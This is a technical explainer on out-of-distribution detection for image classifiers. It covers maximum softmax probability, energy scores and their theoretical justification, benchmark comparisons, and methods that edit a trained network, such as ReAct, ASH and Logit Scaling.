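# Out-of-distribution detection with energy-based scores and its failure under semantic shift

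## What an out-of-distribution detector has to decide

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs from a different distribution than the model's training data. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). Much of the research concerns classifiers, because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even if none of them fits. A detector alongside the classifier determines whether the system uses or withholds the classifier's output.

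Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) gave the task its present form in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They posed two problems, predicting whether a classifier will get a test example wrong and predicting whether an example comes from a different distribution than the training data. They proposed the same detector for both, the largest probability that the classifier assigns to any class, which later papers call the maximum softmax probability (MSP). In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) trace interest in the neighbouring field of anomaly detection back to 1969. They also discuss open-set recognition, in which a system must classify known classes and reject unknown ones, and regard it as essentially the same problem as OOD detection for a classifier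 with several classes.

Dermatology shows how harmful a wrong acceptance can be. Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) studied photographs of skin conditions in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* The 26 most common conditions made up about 80% of cases. The other 20% were rare conditions with too few examples, sometimes only one, for a classifier to learn each individually. If a detector accepts a photograph of a rare condition, the classifier labels it as a common condition that the patient does not have. If the detector rejects it, the system can defer to a clinician. A needless rejection takes some of the clinician's time, whereas a wrong acceptance can leave a disease untreated. Guha Roy and colleagues graded each rare condition by how bad the complications could then become.

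### Why a classifier always names a known class

Take a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs. For each image the network computes one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the logits are 2 for cat and 0 for dog, the exponentials are 7.39 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The classifier outputs "cat", the class with the larger probability.

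If the same network receives a photograph of an aeroplane, it still computes two logits, and softmax converts them into two probabilities that sum to one. Neither label is right, but one of them must receive a probability of at least 0.5 (or 1/K with K classes), and the classifier outputs it. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) shows a network labelling a picture of rocks "baseball" for this reason. Adding an "other" class is only a partial remedy. Bendale and Boult point out that developers can train on the unwanted objects they foresee, but no training set holds every possible unknown.

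Bendale and Boult report that only a small fraction of inputs that fit no class receive nearly even probabilities. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%. This happens partly because the exponential magnifies small differences between logits. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a deeper cause in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. In their example of a cat-and-dog classifier, training encourages only features that separate cats from dogs. An aeroplane that happens to share some of the cat-like features can therefore get a confident "cat", however little it resembles one. They distinguish uncertainty about which known label fits from uncertainty about whether any label fits.

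### A score and a threshold

Detection is possible at all because the probabilities can mislead as statements of confidence and still be useful for ranking. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that OOD and misclassified examples tend to have lower maximum probabilities than correctly classified ones, even where both are high. A detector exploits such a difference by comparing a number with a cut-off. In the notation of Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, it consists of a scoring function s, which maps an image x to a real number, and a threshold τ:

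- if s(x) ≥ τ, treat x as in-distribution and accept it;
- if s(x) < τ, treat x as out-of-distribution and reject it.

MSP is one choice of s. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) introduced the energy score, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, as a replacement for MSP. Whichever score a developer picks, the detector can use only the information about the input that this single number retains.

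Liu and colleagues choose the threshold τ from ID data alone, so that a large fraction of ID inputs passes. Developers usually have little alternative, because they have no representative sample of the inputs they failed to foresee. They can therefore control how many familiar inputs the detector rejects, as long as those inputs keep resembling the ones used to set τ. The number of unfamiliar inputs that get through is outside their control, because it depends on where the scores of those inputs fall.

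### New classes and new appearances

Under **semantic shift**, the input belongs to a class absent from training, such as an aeroplane when none of the training photographs show one. Under **covariate shift**, the input belongs to a known class but looks different, such as a pencil sketch of a cat when the training images were photographs. Yang and colleagues formally define covariate shift as a change in P(x), the distribution of images, that leaves P(y|x), the distribution of labels for a given image, unchanged. They define semantic shift as the case where the training and test sets share no classes.

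Semantic shift and covariate shift can occur separately or together, so *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as two independent axes. A system needs a detector for semantic shift when it encounters its first bicycle, and one for covariate shift at night, when its accuracy can drop even if all the objects are familiar.

*Generalized ODIN* (2020) tested combinations of semantic shift and change in appearance on a dataset that contains the same classes as photographs and as sketches. Photographs of one group of classes served as ID data. Photographs of the remaining classes had only a semantic shift, sketches of the original classes had only a change in appearance, and sketches of the remaining classes had both. Photographs of the new classes were the hardest to detect, and sketches of the new classes were the easiest. A detector can therefore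 do well on sketches of new classes while responding mostly to the drawing style, and a test set made up of such sketches would not reveal this.

The sketched cat is literally OOD, because the training data held no sketches, but most current work doesn't count it as such. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, describes the mainstream view that "distribution" means the distribution of labels and that a good model should generalise across changes of appearance. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, likewise counts a blurry picture of a dog as ID because a classifier ought to recognise the dog anyway. Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 baseline, however, counted both new classes and other changes in the input as OOD. Some of its OOD examples were newsgroup subjects withheld from training, which are new classes. Others were product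 reviews given to a classifier of film reviews, where the labels "positive" and "negative" still apply. A reader comparing two papers on "OOD detection" therefore has to check which meaning each one uses.

The definitions leave some cases unclear. Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier of dogs and vehicles that receives a picture of a cat. The cat is a new class according to the list of labels, but if the network has in effect learned to separate animals from vehicles, the cat is just an unfamiliar-looking animal.

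OOD inputs also vary in how closely they resemble the training data. For the cat-and-dog classifier a fox is **near-OOD** and an aeroplane **far-OOD**. Papers draw this line in different places:

- *COOkeD* (2025) reserves "near" for data with a semantic shift alone and "far" for data whose appearance has changed markedly as well.
- Zhang and colleagues go by image content when the ID classes are few. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 varied classes, they found content too ambiguous a guide and grouped the OOD sets by how hard existing detectors find them.

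Under the difficulty-based grouping, "near-OOD is harder" is true by construction and is not a finding about resemblance.

### Rejecting the unfamiliar or rejecting mistakes

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier receives an ordinary photograph of a cat, taken from an awkward angle, and outputs "dog". Whether a detector should reject the photograph depends on what the detector is for. In **new-class detection** the aim is to reject inputs from unknown classes, and the photograph should pass, because cats are a known class. In **failure detection** the aim is to reject inputs that the classifier gets wrong for any reason, and the photograph should not pass. Some authors pursue a third aim, rejecting every input that departs from the training data. The verdicts on the running example are these:

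| Input | Classifier's output | New-class detection | Failure detection | Detection of any shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | cat | accept | accept | accept |
| Photograph of a cat | dog | accept | reject | accept |
| Sketch of a cat | cat | accept | accept | reject |
| Sketch of a cat | dog | accept | reject | reject |
| Photograph of an aeroplane | cat | reject | reject | reject |

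The last row has no counterpart with a correct output. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) notes that a model misclassifies every input from a new class, since the right label is not among its options. A failure detector should therefore reject everything that a new-class detector should reject. The two goals differ only for inputs from known classes that the classifier gets wrong. Giving such an input a low score is correct for failure detection but a mistake for new-class detection.

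Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that where safety is the concern, the real goal is to detect the model's failures. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its output is correct, and they want the detector to reject everything outside it. Because the scope depends on the model, replacing the network changes which inputs the detector should reject, even if the training data stay the same. An example with altered brightness shows why they distrust the broader notion of OOD. A network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on unaltered test images to 80.4% when they doubled the brightness factor, and to 37.9% at a factor of four. There is no obvious brightness at which the images stop being in-distribution, but it is easy to check on labelled data whether the network classified a given image correctly.

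Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) make a related complaint in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Researchers commonly present OOD detection as a way to prevent silent errors, but then test their methods against "outlier" and "inlier" labels, regardless of whether the classifier erred. This choice of test affects which method looks best. According to Yang and colleagues, studies that test for failures consistently show that no modern detector outperforms plain MSP.

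The case for new-class detection is narrower but sound. Yang and colleagues point to systems that collect examples of unfamiliar objects in order to learn them later. Misclassified examples of known classes are of no use to such systems. Jaeger and colleagues also allow for this use by leaving misclassified ID inputs out of the test when they measure performance on new classes. The argument has not produced a common practice. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) still finds that current metrics largely treat the two abilities independently. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns vision-based landing, sides with Guérin and colleagues in treating OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for a model's errors.

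### Measuring a detector

A detector can make two kinds of mistake, and the usual measures count them separately. With ID as the positive class, a true positive is an ID input that the detector accepts and a false positive is an OOD input that it accepts. Then

- true positive rate (TPR) = accepted ID inputs / all ID inputs;
- false positive rate (FPR) = accepted OOD inputs / all OOD inputs.

Lowering τ can raise the TPR and FPR but never reduces either. To compare detectors, researchers set τ so that the TPR is 95% and report the resulting FPR, called **FPR95**. This is the share of OOD inputs accepted when 95% of ID inputs are accepted, so lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reported a reduction in FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%.

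Zhang and colleagues reverse this convention and treat OOD as the positive class, so their false positives are ID inputs that the detector rejects. Their "FPR@95" is the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. The two versions of FPR@95 can differ considerably for the same detector and data.

The other standard measure, **AUROC**, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the threshold τ varies, so it does not depend on the choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. A perfect detector therefore reaches 100%, and random scores give 50%. Swapping the positive and negative classes and negating the score leaves AUROC unchanged.

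A small case is easy to work by hand. Let three ID inputs score 9, 7 and 6, and two OOD inputs score 8 and 5. There are 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of one ID and one OOD input:

- 9 beats both 8 and 5, which gives two correct pairs;
- 7 beats 5 and loses to 8, which gives one;
- 6 also beats 5 and loses to 8, which gives one.

Four of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. The curve gives the same result. As τ falls, the detector accepts the inputs in the order 9, 8, 7, 6, 5. The TPR is 1/3 when it accepts the first OOD input, which raises the FPR from 0 to 1/2, and 1 when it accepts the second. The area is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1 = 2/3. To accept at least 95% of the three ID inputs, the detector must accept all three, so τ can be no higher than 6. At that threshold it accepts the OOD input with score 8 and rejects the one with score 5, so FPR95 is 50%.

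## Computing a score from the logits

The cheapest source of a detection score is the list of logits that the classifier computes anyway. Scores of this kind are **post-hoc**: a developer can add them to an already trained classifier without retraining it. For an input with logits z₁, …, z_K, the three simplest are

- MSP = maxₖ exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ);
- max-logit = maxₖ zₖ, the largest logit without any normalisation;
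- energy score = log Σₖ exp(zₖ).

All three scores should be high for ID inputs and low for OOD inputs. "Energy" alone means the negative of the energy score, so an OOD input should have high energy. Sign conventions differ between papers. For example, *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) negates all three formulas, so a high value marks an input as OOD.

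ODIN, the method that *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* introduced in 2017, changes MSP in two ways. It divides every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax:

pₖ(x; T) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities towards one another. The settings in use are drastic: Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, set T to 1,000 when they ran ODIN as a baseline. ODIN also alters the image slightly before scoring it. For each pixel it finds the direction that raises the probability of the predicted class ŷ, and it moves the pixel a small distance ε that way:

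x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log p_ŷ(x; T))

The score is the largest probability for the altered image x̃. The method relies on this change raising the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images. The method also requires an extra backward and forward pass through the network, and the developer must choose T and ε.

### From the Gibbs distribution to the energy score

Liu and colleagues derived the energy score from energy-based models, which assign a low number to configurations that resemble the observed data and a high number to others. Let E(x, y) be the energy of pairing input x with label y. The Gibbs distribution, which comes from statistical physics, turns these energies into probabilities:

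p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)/T) / Σ_y′ exp(−E(x, y′)/T)

The denominator sums over all labels, so it depends on x alone. Its logarithm times −T is the Helmholtz free energy of x:

E(x) = −T · log Σ_y′ exp(−E(x, y′)/T)

A classifier's softmax has the same form as the Gibbs distribution, with z_y in the place of −E(x, y). Liu and colleagues therefore set E(x, y) = −z_y, and the free energy becomes

E(x) = −T · log Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

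At T = 1, the energy score defined above is the negative log of the sum of the exponentiated logits. The network doesn't have to change, because softmax already computes this sum as its denominator. The energy score keeps the sum, which the softmax probabilities discard.

### How the scores differ

Taking the logarithm of the formula for MSP gives an identity that links all three scores:

log MSP = max-logit − energy score

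The logarithm preserves order, so ranking inputs by MSP is the same as ranking them by this difference. Liu and colleagues regard the subtraction as a flaw, because ID inputs tend to have both a high max-logit and a high energy score, so much of the signal cancels. In their example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, gave nearly the same MSP to a CIFAR-10 image (1.0) and a photograph of a house number from another dataset, SVHN (0.99), but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

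The same identity shows how close energy and max-logit are. It rearranges to energy score = max-logit + log(1/MSP). With K classes MSP is at least 1/K and below 1, so

max-logit < energy score ≤ max-logit + log K

Guarrera and colleagues give the general version, in which the upper limit is T · log K above the max-logit. At T = 1, the gap between the two scores can reach 2.3 for ten classes, 4.6 for a hundred and 6.9 for a thousand, but only when all the logits are equal. At an MSP of 0.99, the gap is only 0.01.

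Three logit vectors from a three-class network show what each score responds to:

| Logits | MSP | Max-logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1, 0) | 0.9995 | 9 | 9.00 |
| (5, −3, −4) | 0.9995 | 5 | 5.00 |
| (6, 6, 6) | 0.33 | 6 | 7.10 |

The vector (5, −3, −4) is (9, 1, 0) with 4 subtracted from every entry. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so at any given temperature the two vectors have the same MSP. Their max-logit and energy scores differ by 4. If weak evidence for every class is a sign of an unfamiliar input, the energy score retains useful information that MSP loses.

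The three-way tie (6, 6, 6) has the lowest MSP possible with three classes. An energy detector with threshold τ = 6.5 still accepts it, but rejects (5, −3, −4), where the classifier assigns nearly all the probability to one class. Max-logit ranks the two vectors in the same order, but energy widens the gap because the tie adds log 3, or 1.10, to the largest logit. This increase grows with the number of classes. With a thousand classes, logits of 6 throughout give an energy score of 12.91, while a single 9 among 999 zeros gives 9.12.

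Accepting a tie is bad for failure detection because the classifier has no basis for choosing a label. It is more defensible for new-class detection, since a cluttered photograph may contain good evidence for three known classes at once.

### Does a high energy score mean a high density?

Liu and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason to prefer energy to MSP. They call energy scores "provably aligned with the density of inputs". The density p(x) describes how likely the training distribution is to produce inputs near x, and a detector that knew it could simply reject inputs in sparsely populated regions. The argument applies the Gibbs form to inputs instead of labels:

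p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Here Z is the total of exp(−E) over all possible inputs. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) points out that Z is the same for every input, so dropping it doesn't affect the ranking. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) repeats the "provably aligned" claim as a reason for using energy as its main score.

But the formula only defines a density. Almost any function from inputs to numbers yields one in this way, and the open question is whether it resembles the distribution of the training data. Ordinary classifier training gives no such guarantee. Suppose a second network computes the logits of the first plus a quantity c(x), which may vary from input to input but is the same for every class:

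z′ₖ(x) = zₖ(x) + c(x)

In the softmax, exp(c(x)) multiplies the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The probabilities are therefore unchanged. So is the cross-entropy loss, the usual training objective, which is −log p_y for an input with correct label y. The energy score does change:

log Σₖ exp(zₖ + c(x)) = c(x) + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

If c(x) is minus the original energy score, every input scores zero. If it is minus twice the original score, the detector ranks inputs in reverse, and an AUROC of 90% becomes 10%. The classifier's predictions, accuracy and training loss are the same in each case, so minimising the loss cannot favour the network with the useful score over the one with the reversed score.

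The objection predates the energy score. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) noted that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged but changes log p(x). They called this an extra degree of freedom and added a training term to use it. Elflein (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, describes the same gap using Dirichlet distributions, which are distributions over probability vectors. If the exponentiated logits are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, their sum expresses how certain the model is. Cross-entropy constrains only the ratios between the exponentiated logits, so Elflein concludes that uncertainty estimates based on the sum are meaningless for models trained this way. Li, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, later stated the objection as a theorem with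 Burapacheep.

Liu and colleagues had a further argument, based on gradients. For an input with correct label y, the loss at T = 1 is

−z_y + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Lowering it raises the correct logit. Because that logit dominates the sum, they reason, training raises the energy score of ID inputs. The loss, however, also contains the energy score itself, with a plus sign. To see the net effect, treat the logits as free to move and take one small gradient step of size η. The correct logit rises by η(1 − p_y), every other logit falls by η·pₖ, and the energy score changes by approximately

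η · (p_y − Σₖ pₖ²)

This is positive whenever the correct class is the most probable one, and it can be negative when the network misclassifies the input. The gradient argument therefore holds as a tendency during training for inputs the network already classifies correctly. It does not show that the scores follow the density of those inputs, and the loss has no term for inputs outside the training set.

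### What training and architecture can still contribute

The last layer of an actual network computes zₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ, where h is the penultimate features, the activations of the last hidden layer. In the gradient step above, the changes to the K logits sum to zero. The updates to the weight vectors wₖ also sum to zero under ordinary stochastic gradient descent, so the sum of the weight vectors stays at its small random starting value. Weight decay, a standard practice that shrinks all weights a little at each step, brings this sum closer to zero. The average logit then stays near zero for every input, so c(x) is not random.

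In such a network the added constant is no longer free. Since log pₖ = zₖ − energy score, averaging over the classes gives

energy score = −(1/K) · Σₖ log pₖ

The energy score then depends only on the softmax probabilities, but it differs from MSP. It is high when the classifier gives the other classes minute probabilities, such as a millionth rather than a thousandth. With few classes, MSP is close to 1 in either case. This difference may explain much of the energy score's practical success without reference to density. A network whose logits average zero also could not produce both (9, 1, 0) and (5, −3, −4), since both become (5.67, −2.33, −3.33) once the average is zero. Other training procedures can leave the average away from zero. For example, Adam, a popular optimiser, scales the step for each weight separately and so does not preserve the sum.

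Burapacheep and Li go further and restrict the network so that a density reading becomes possible. They scale the features of every input to length one, which places them on a sphere, and give each class a mean direction μₖ, also of length one. They assume that the features of a class follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart on a sphere of a bell curve, with density proportional to exp(κ·μₖ·h). The number κ sets how tightly the features cluster. If all classes are equally frequent, the density of the features is

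p(h) = constant × Σₖ exp(κ·μₖ·h)

The exponents in p(h) are the network's logits, so the log of the sum of the exponentiated logits equals log p(h) up to a constant. Each logit is a multiple of the dot product of two unit vectors, which prevents the network from adding an arbitrary function of the input, c(x), to every logit. When class frequencies differ, the sum weights each exponential by the frequency of its class.

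The result concerns the density of features, and two different images can have the same features. It also requires the features to follow the assumed distribution. Burapacheep and Li train with a classification loss that maximises p(y | h), so the fit of p(h) is still an assumption.

Their experiments give mixed evidence that the restriction helps. With ImageNet as ID data and a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, average FPR95 on three far-OOD sets was 15.27% for their score and 38.39% for ordinary energy. The two networks were trained differently, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to the density reading. With CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, their score's average FPR95 on near-OOD data was 61.83%, slightly worse than the 58.84% for plain MSP on an ordinary network.

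Training the model to estimate input density did not help either. In Grathwohl and colleagues' test on SVHN images, a CIFAR-10 model trained this way reached an AUROC of 0.67 with log p(x) and 0.89 with its own maximum softmax probability (MSP).

### The results of 2020

The case for energy over MSP therefore has to be empirical. Liu and colleagues compared the two on WideResNets, a type of convolutional network, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and six other image collections as OOD data. The results without any fine-tuning, in per cent, were these:

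| OOD data | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28 | 52.79 | 88.50 | 85.22 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 48.49 | 35.59 | 91.89 | 90.96 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 59.48 | 40.14 | 88.20 | 89.89 |
| LSUN, cropped (scenes) | 30.80 | 8.26 | 95.65 | 98.35 |
| LSUN, resized (scenes) | 52.15 | 27.58 | 91.37 | 94.24 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 56.03 | 33.68 | 89.83 | 92.62 |
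| Average | 51.04 | 33.01 | 90.90 | 91.88 |

The paper's headline result was an 18-point drop in average FPR95. AUROC rose by less than one point on average and fell on Textures and SVHN. The two measures can move in different directions because FPR95 describes a single threshold, whereas AUROC equals one minus the false positive rate averaged over all levels of the true positive rate. On Textures, the averaged false positive rate rose from 11.5% to 14.8%, even though the rate at the 95% level fell. Energy therefore let through more textures than MSP did at some stricter thresholds. A developer willing to reject more than 5% of familiar inputs might have been better off with MSP on such data.

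On CIFAR-100, average FPR95 fell from 80.41% to 73.60%, and AUROC rose from 75.53% to 79.56%. Most of the improvement in FPR95 came from the cropped LSUN images, where it fell from 66.54% to 35.32%. Over the other five sets, the average fell only from 83.2% to 81.3%, and on SVHN the rate rose slightly. With either score, the detector accepted about four out of five unfamiliar inputs from those five sets, which makes it of little use as a safeguard.

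Another post-hoc score, the Mahalanobis score, outperformed energy on CIFAR-100 in those tests, with an FPR95 of 54.04%. It measures how far an input's features lie from the class averages. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was higher than energy's, at 93.27%, but its FPR95 was worse, at 37.08%. Liu and colleagues stressed that energy, unlike Mahalanobis and ODIN, needs no tuning. They obtained much larger gains by fine-tuning the network on additional outlier images instead of only computing a score on a finished classifier.

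### Temperature

ODIN had shown that a high temperature improves MSP, so Liu and colleagues tried raising T from 1 to 1,000 for the energy score on the CIFAR-10 network, but this made FPR95 worse. They recommend T = 1, which leaves the formula with no parameter to tune.

An approximation explains why temperature works in opposite directions. When T is much larger than the logits, exp(zₖ/T) is close to 1 + zₖ/T. Substituting this into the two scores gives

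- for MSP: (1/K) · (1 + (max-logit − average logit)/T);
- for energy: T · log K + average logit.

At high temperature, MSP ranks inputs by how far the largest logit exceeds the average logit. This measures the strength of the evidence better than MSP at T = 1, which for a confident prediction depends mainly on the gap between the largest and second-largest logits. Energy at high temperature ranks inputs by the average logit, giving the largest no special weight. If training has kept that average near zero for every input, the scores barely differ between inputs.

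The approximation also suggests that ODIN and energy at their usual settings should behave similarly on such a network, because both roughly follow the max-logit. Their average FPR95 was similar in the 2020 tests, at 35.71% for ODIN and 33.01% for energy on CIFAR-10, and 74.64% and 73.60% on CIFAR-100.

### Which logits help depends on the network

Later tests on larger networks overturned the simple ordering of 2020. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, compared the three basic scores on several networks with ImageNet as ID data. Each of the three scores had the lowest FPR95 on one of these networks:

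| Network | MSP | Max-logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.82 | 80.26 | 86.06 |
| MobileNetV3 | 74.95 | 66.39 | 64.33 |
| Swin Transformer | 54.19 | 47.94 | 48.67 |

Averaged over six networks and six OOD sets, energy had a slightly lower FPR95 than MSP (56.40% against 58.30%) but also a lower AUROC (80.66% against 82.12%).

Shijo and colleagues attribute the pattern to how each score uses the logits below the largest. Max-logit leaves them out. Energy adds their exponentials to the score, so high values count as evidence that the input is familiar. MSP gives them a minus sign, so high values count as evidence against familiarity. The minus sign works better on ResNet-50d, the plus sign works better on MobileNetV3, and leaving these logits out works best on the Swin Transformer.

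The type of network does not by itself determine whether energy beats MSP. On a vision transformer that Burapacheep and Li fine-tuned, energy had an average far-OOD FPR95 of 85.34%, against 51.99% for MSP. On the vision transformer that Shijo and colleagues tested, energy did better than MSP, with 40.86% against 45.21%. The OOD sets overlap only partly, but a reversal this large suggests that the way a network was trained matters too, so a developer cannot assume that energy will beat MSP on a new network.

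Individual logits vary just as much in usefulness. Shijo and colleagues sorted each image's 1,000 logits by size and tested each rank alone as a score. On Eva, a large transformer, the 190th and 900th largest logits separated ImageNet from iNaturalist's nature photographs about as well as the largest did, while the 2nd and 350th barely separated them. On ResNet-50d, the 350th was also useful. For each network, the useful ranks were similar across OOD sets.

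Their method, ATLI, therefore selects ranks separately for each network:

ATLI(x) = z̃₍₁₎ + (1/|M|) · Σ_{i∈M} sᵢ · z̃₍ᵢ₎

Here z̃₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th largest logit, standardised by its mean and standard deviation over the training data. M is the set of selected ranks (100 out of 1,000 in the main experiments), and sᵢ is a sign. Shijo and colleagues choose M and the signs using two kinds of artificial substitutes for OOD data: equal blends of two training images from different classes, and feature vectors drawn from the tails of a Gaussian fitted to the training features. M contains the ranks that best separate training data from these substitutes. The sign sᵢ is +1 if the i-th largest logit is on average at least as high for training data as for the substitutes, and −1 otherwise.

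ATLI reached an average FPR95 of 47.78%, compared with 54.51% for max-logit, and 1,000 training images were enough to set it up. The benefit of choosing ranks for each network is less certain. Using the 10th to 80th largest logits on every network gave nearly the same average AUROC (86.75% against 86.86%) but a higher FPR95 (50.20%). On MobileNetV3, the fixed range had a lower FPR95 than the adaptive version, which plain energy also beat. Shijo and colleagues acknowledge that choosing ranks from artificial outliers remains difficult.

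*TriScore* (2026) keeps all the logits but subtracts each class's mean logit, estimated on ID data, before computing the energy. A trained network may give some classes higher logits than others on average, and the subtraction removes this bias from the energy score. An arbitrary c(x) can still be added to all of an input's logits, because the method subtracts the same K means for every input.

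## Changing the network to separate the scores

Every score so far uses the trained network's logits unchanged. Two families of methods change the logits first to move the energy scores of ID and OOD inputs further apart. One modifies a trained network at inference time, mostly between the penultimate features and the last layer. The other trains the network on **auxiliary outliers**, images that a developer collects or makes to stand in for unfamiliar inputs.

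### Editing a trained network

Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, credit the work on ReAct with the discovery that OOD inputs often produce abnormally high activations in the penultimate layer. ReAct clips these activations by replacing each feature hᵢ with min(hᵢ, c), where the ceiling c comes from statistics of the training data, and then computes the logits and the score as usual.

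A toy network with three features, two classes and no bias terms shows the effect. The class weights are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0.5), and the ceiling is 2.

| Input | Features | Logits | Energy score | Clipped features | New logits | New energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | (1, 1, 8) | 9, 5 | 9.02 | (1, 1, 2) | 3, 2 | 3.31 |
| ID | (2, 2, 2) | 4, 3 | 4.31 | (2, 2, 2) | 4, 3 | 4.31 |

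Before clipping, the third feature contributes 8 of the 9 points in the OOD input's largest logit, and the detector ranks the OOD input far above the ID one. Clipping removes most of that feature and doesn't change the ID input, so the ID input then ranks higher.

The reversal depends on the ID input having no very large feature. An ID input with features (5, 1, 1) scores 6.01 before clipping and 3.20 afterwards, slightly below the clipped OOD input's score. ReAct also doesn't change the score of an OOD input whose features are all below the ceiling.

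DICE estimates how much each weight in the last layer contributes to its class's logit, on average over the training data. It keeps the weights with the largest contributions and sets the others to zero, so that they no longer add to the logits of an unfamiliar input.

ASH works on each input separately and needs no training data. It keeps an input's largest activations and sets the rest to zero. This does little harm to classification, as Djurisic and colleagues had found in earlier work that a network still performs well with up to 90% of its activations removed, lowest first. ASH-P makes no further change. ASH-B sets all the remaining activations to one common value, and ASH-S multiplies them by a factor that depends on the input. SCALE applies such a factor to all the activations without pruning any.

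The factor comes from the ratio

r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of the largest p per cent)

The ratio r is close to 1 if a few activations dominate and larger if the total is spread more evenly. ASH-S and SCALE multiply the activations by exp(r). Djurisic and colleagues' Logit Scaling (LTS) leaves the activations unchanged and multiplies the logits by r². In the toy network, with only the largest of the three activations in the denominator, r is 10/8 = 1.25 for the OOD input and 6/2 = 3 for the ID input. The logits grow by factors of 1.56 and 9, and the energy scores become 14.06 and 36.00, so the ID input now ranks first without any clipping. A larger factor raises the score only if the largest logit is positive, and it lowers the score if all the logits are negative.

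SCALE and LTS are closely related because multiplying every feature by the same number also multiplies every logit by it, apart from the bias terms. On a network without biases, the two methods differ only in how they turn r into a factor. Djurisic and colleagues consider it an advantage that LTS cannot affect accuracy, whereas ReAct, DICE, ASH and SCALE can change the predicted class. A developer can avoid this problem with any of these four methods by taking the label from the original logits and only the score from the edited ones, but this requires a second pass through the last layer.

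The published gains are large. Djurisic and colleagues compared the methods on a DenseNet-101, a convolutional network, and averaged the results over six far-OOD sets. They took the figures for every method except SCALE and LTS from their earlier paper on ASH.

| Method | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, unedited | 26.55 | 68.45 | 94.57 | 81.19 |
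| ReAct | 26.45 | 62.27 | 94.95 | 84.47 |
| DICE | 20.83 | 49.72 | 95.24 | 87.23 |
| ASH-P | 23.45 | 64.53 | 95.22 | 82.71 |
| ASH-B | 20.23 | 48.73 | 96.02 | 88.04 |
| ASH-S | 15.05 | 41.40 | 96.61 | 90.02 |
| SCALE | 12.57 | 38.99 | 97.27 | 90.74 |
| LTS | 12.13 | 37.55 | 97.40 | 90.78 |

Pruning alone helps little. ASH-P lowers FPR95 by 3 to 4 points, while SCALE, which only rescales, lowers it by 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 29 on CIFAR-100. The useful information seems to be how evenly an input's activation is spread, which plain energy doesn't measure.

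These gains do not carry over reliably to other networks. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *FodFoM*, measured an average FPR95 of 30.96% for plain energy, 31.65% for ReAct and 34.30% for DICE, using the same six kinds of OOD data. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports an average AUROC of 77.42% for ASH on another CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, against 90.00% for plain energy, with ASH lower on all six OOD sets. Djurisic and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier methods work only on some architectures. They tested LTS on nine and report lower FPR95 than OptFS, the previous best method across architectures, at about the same AUROC.

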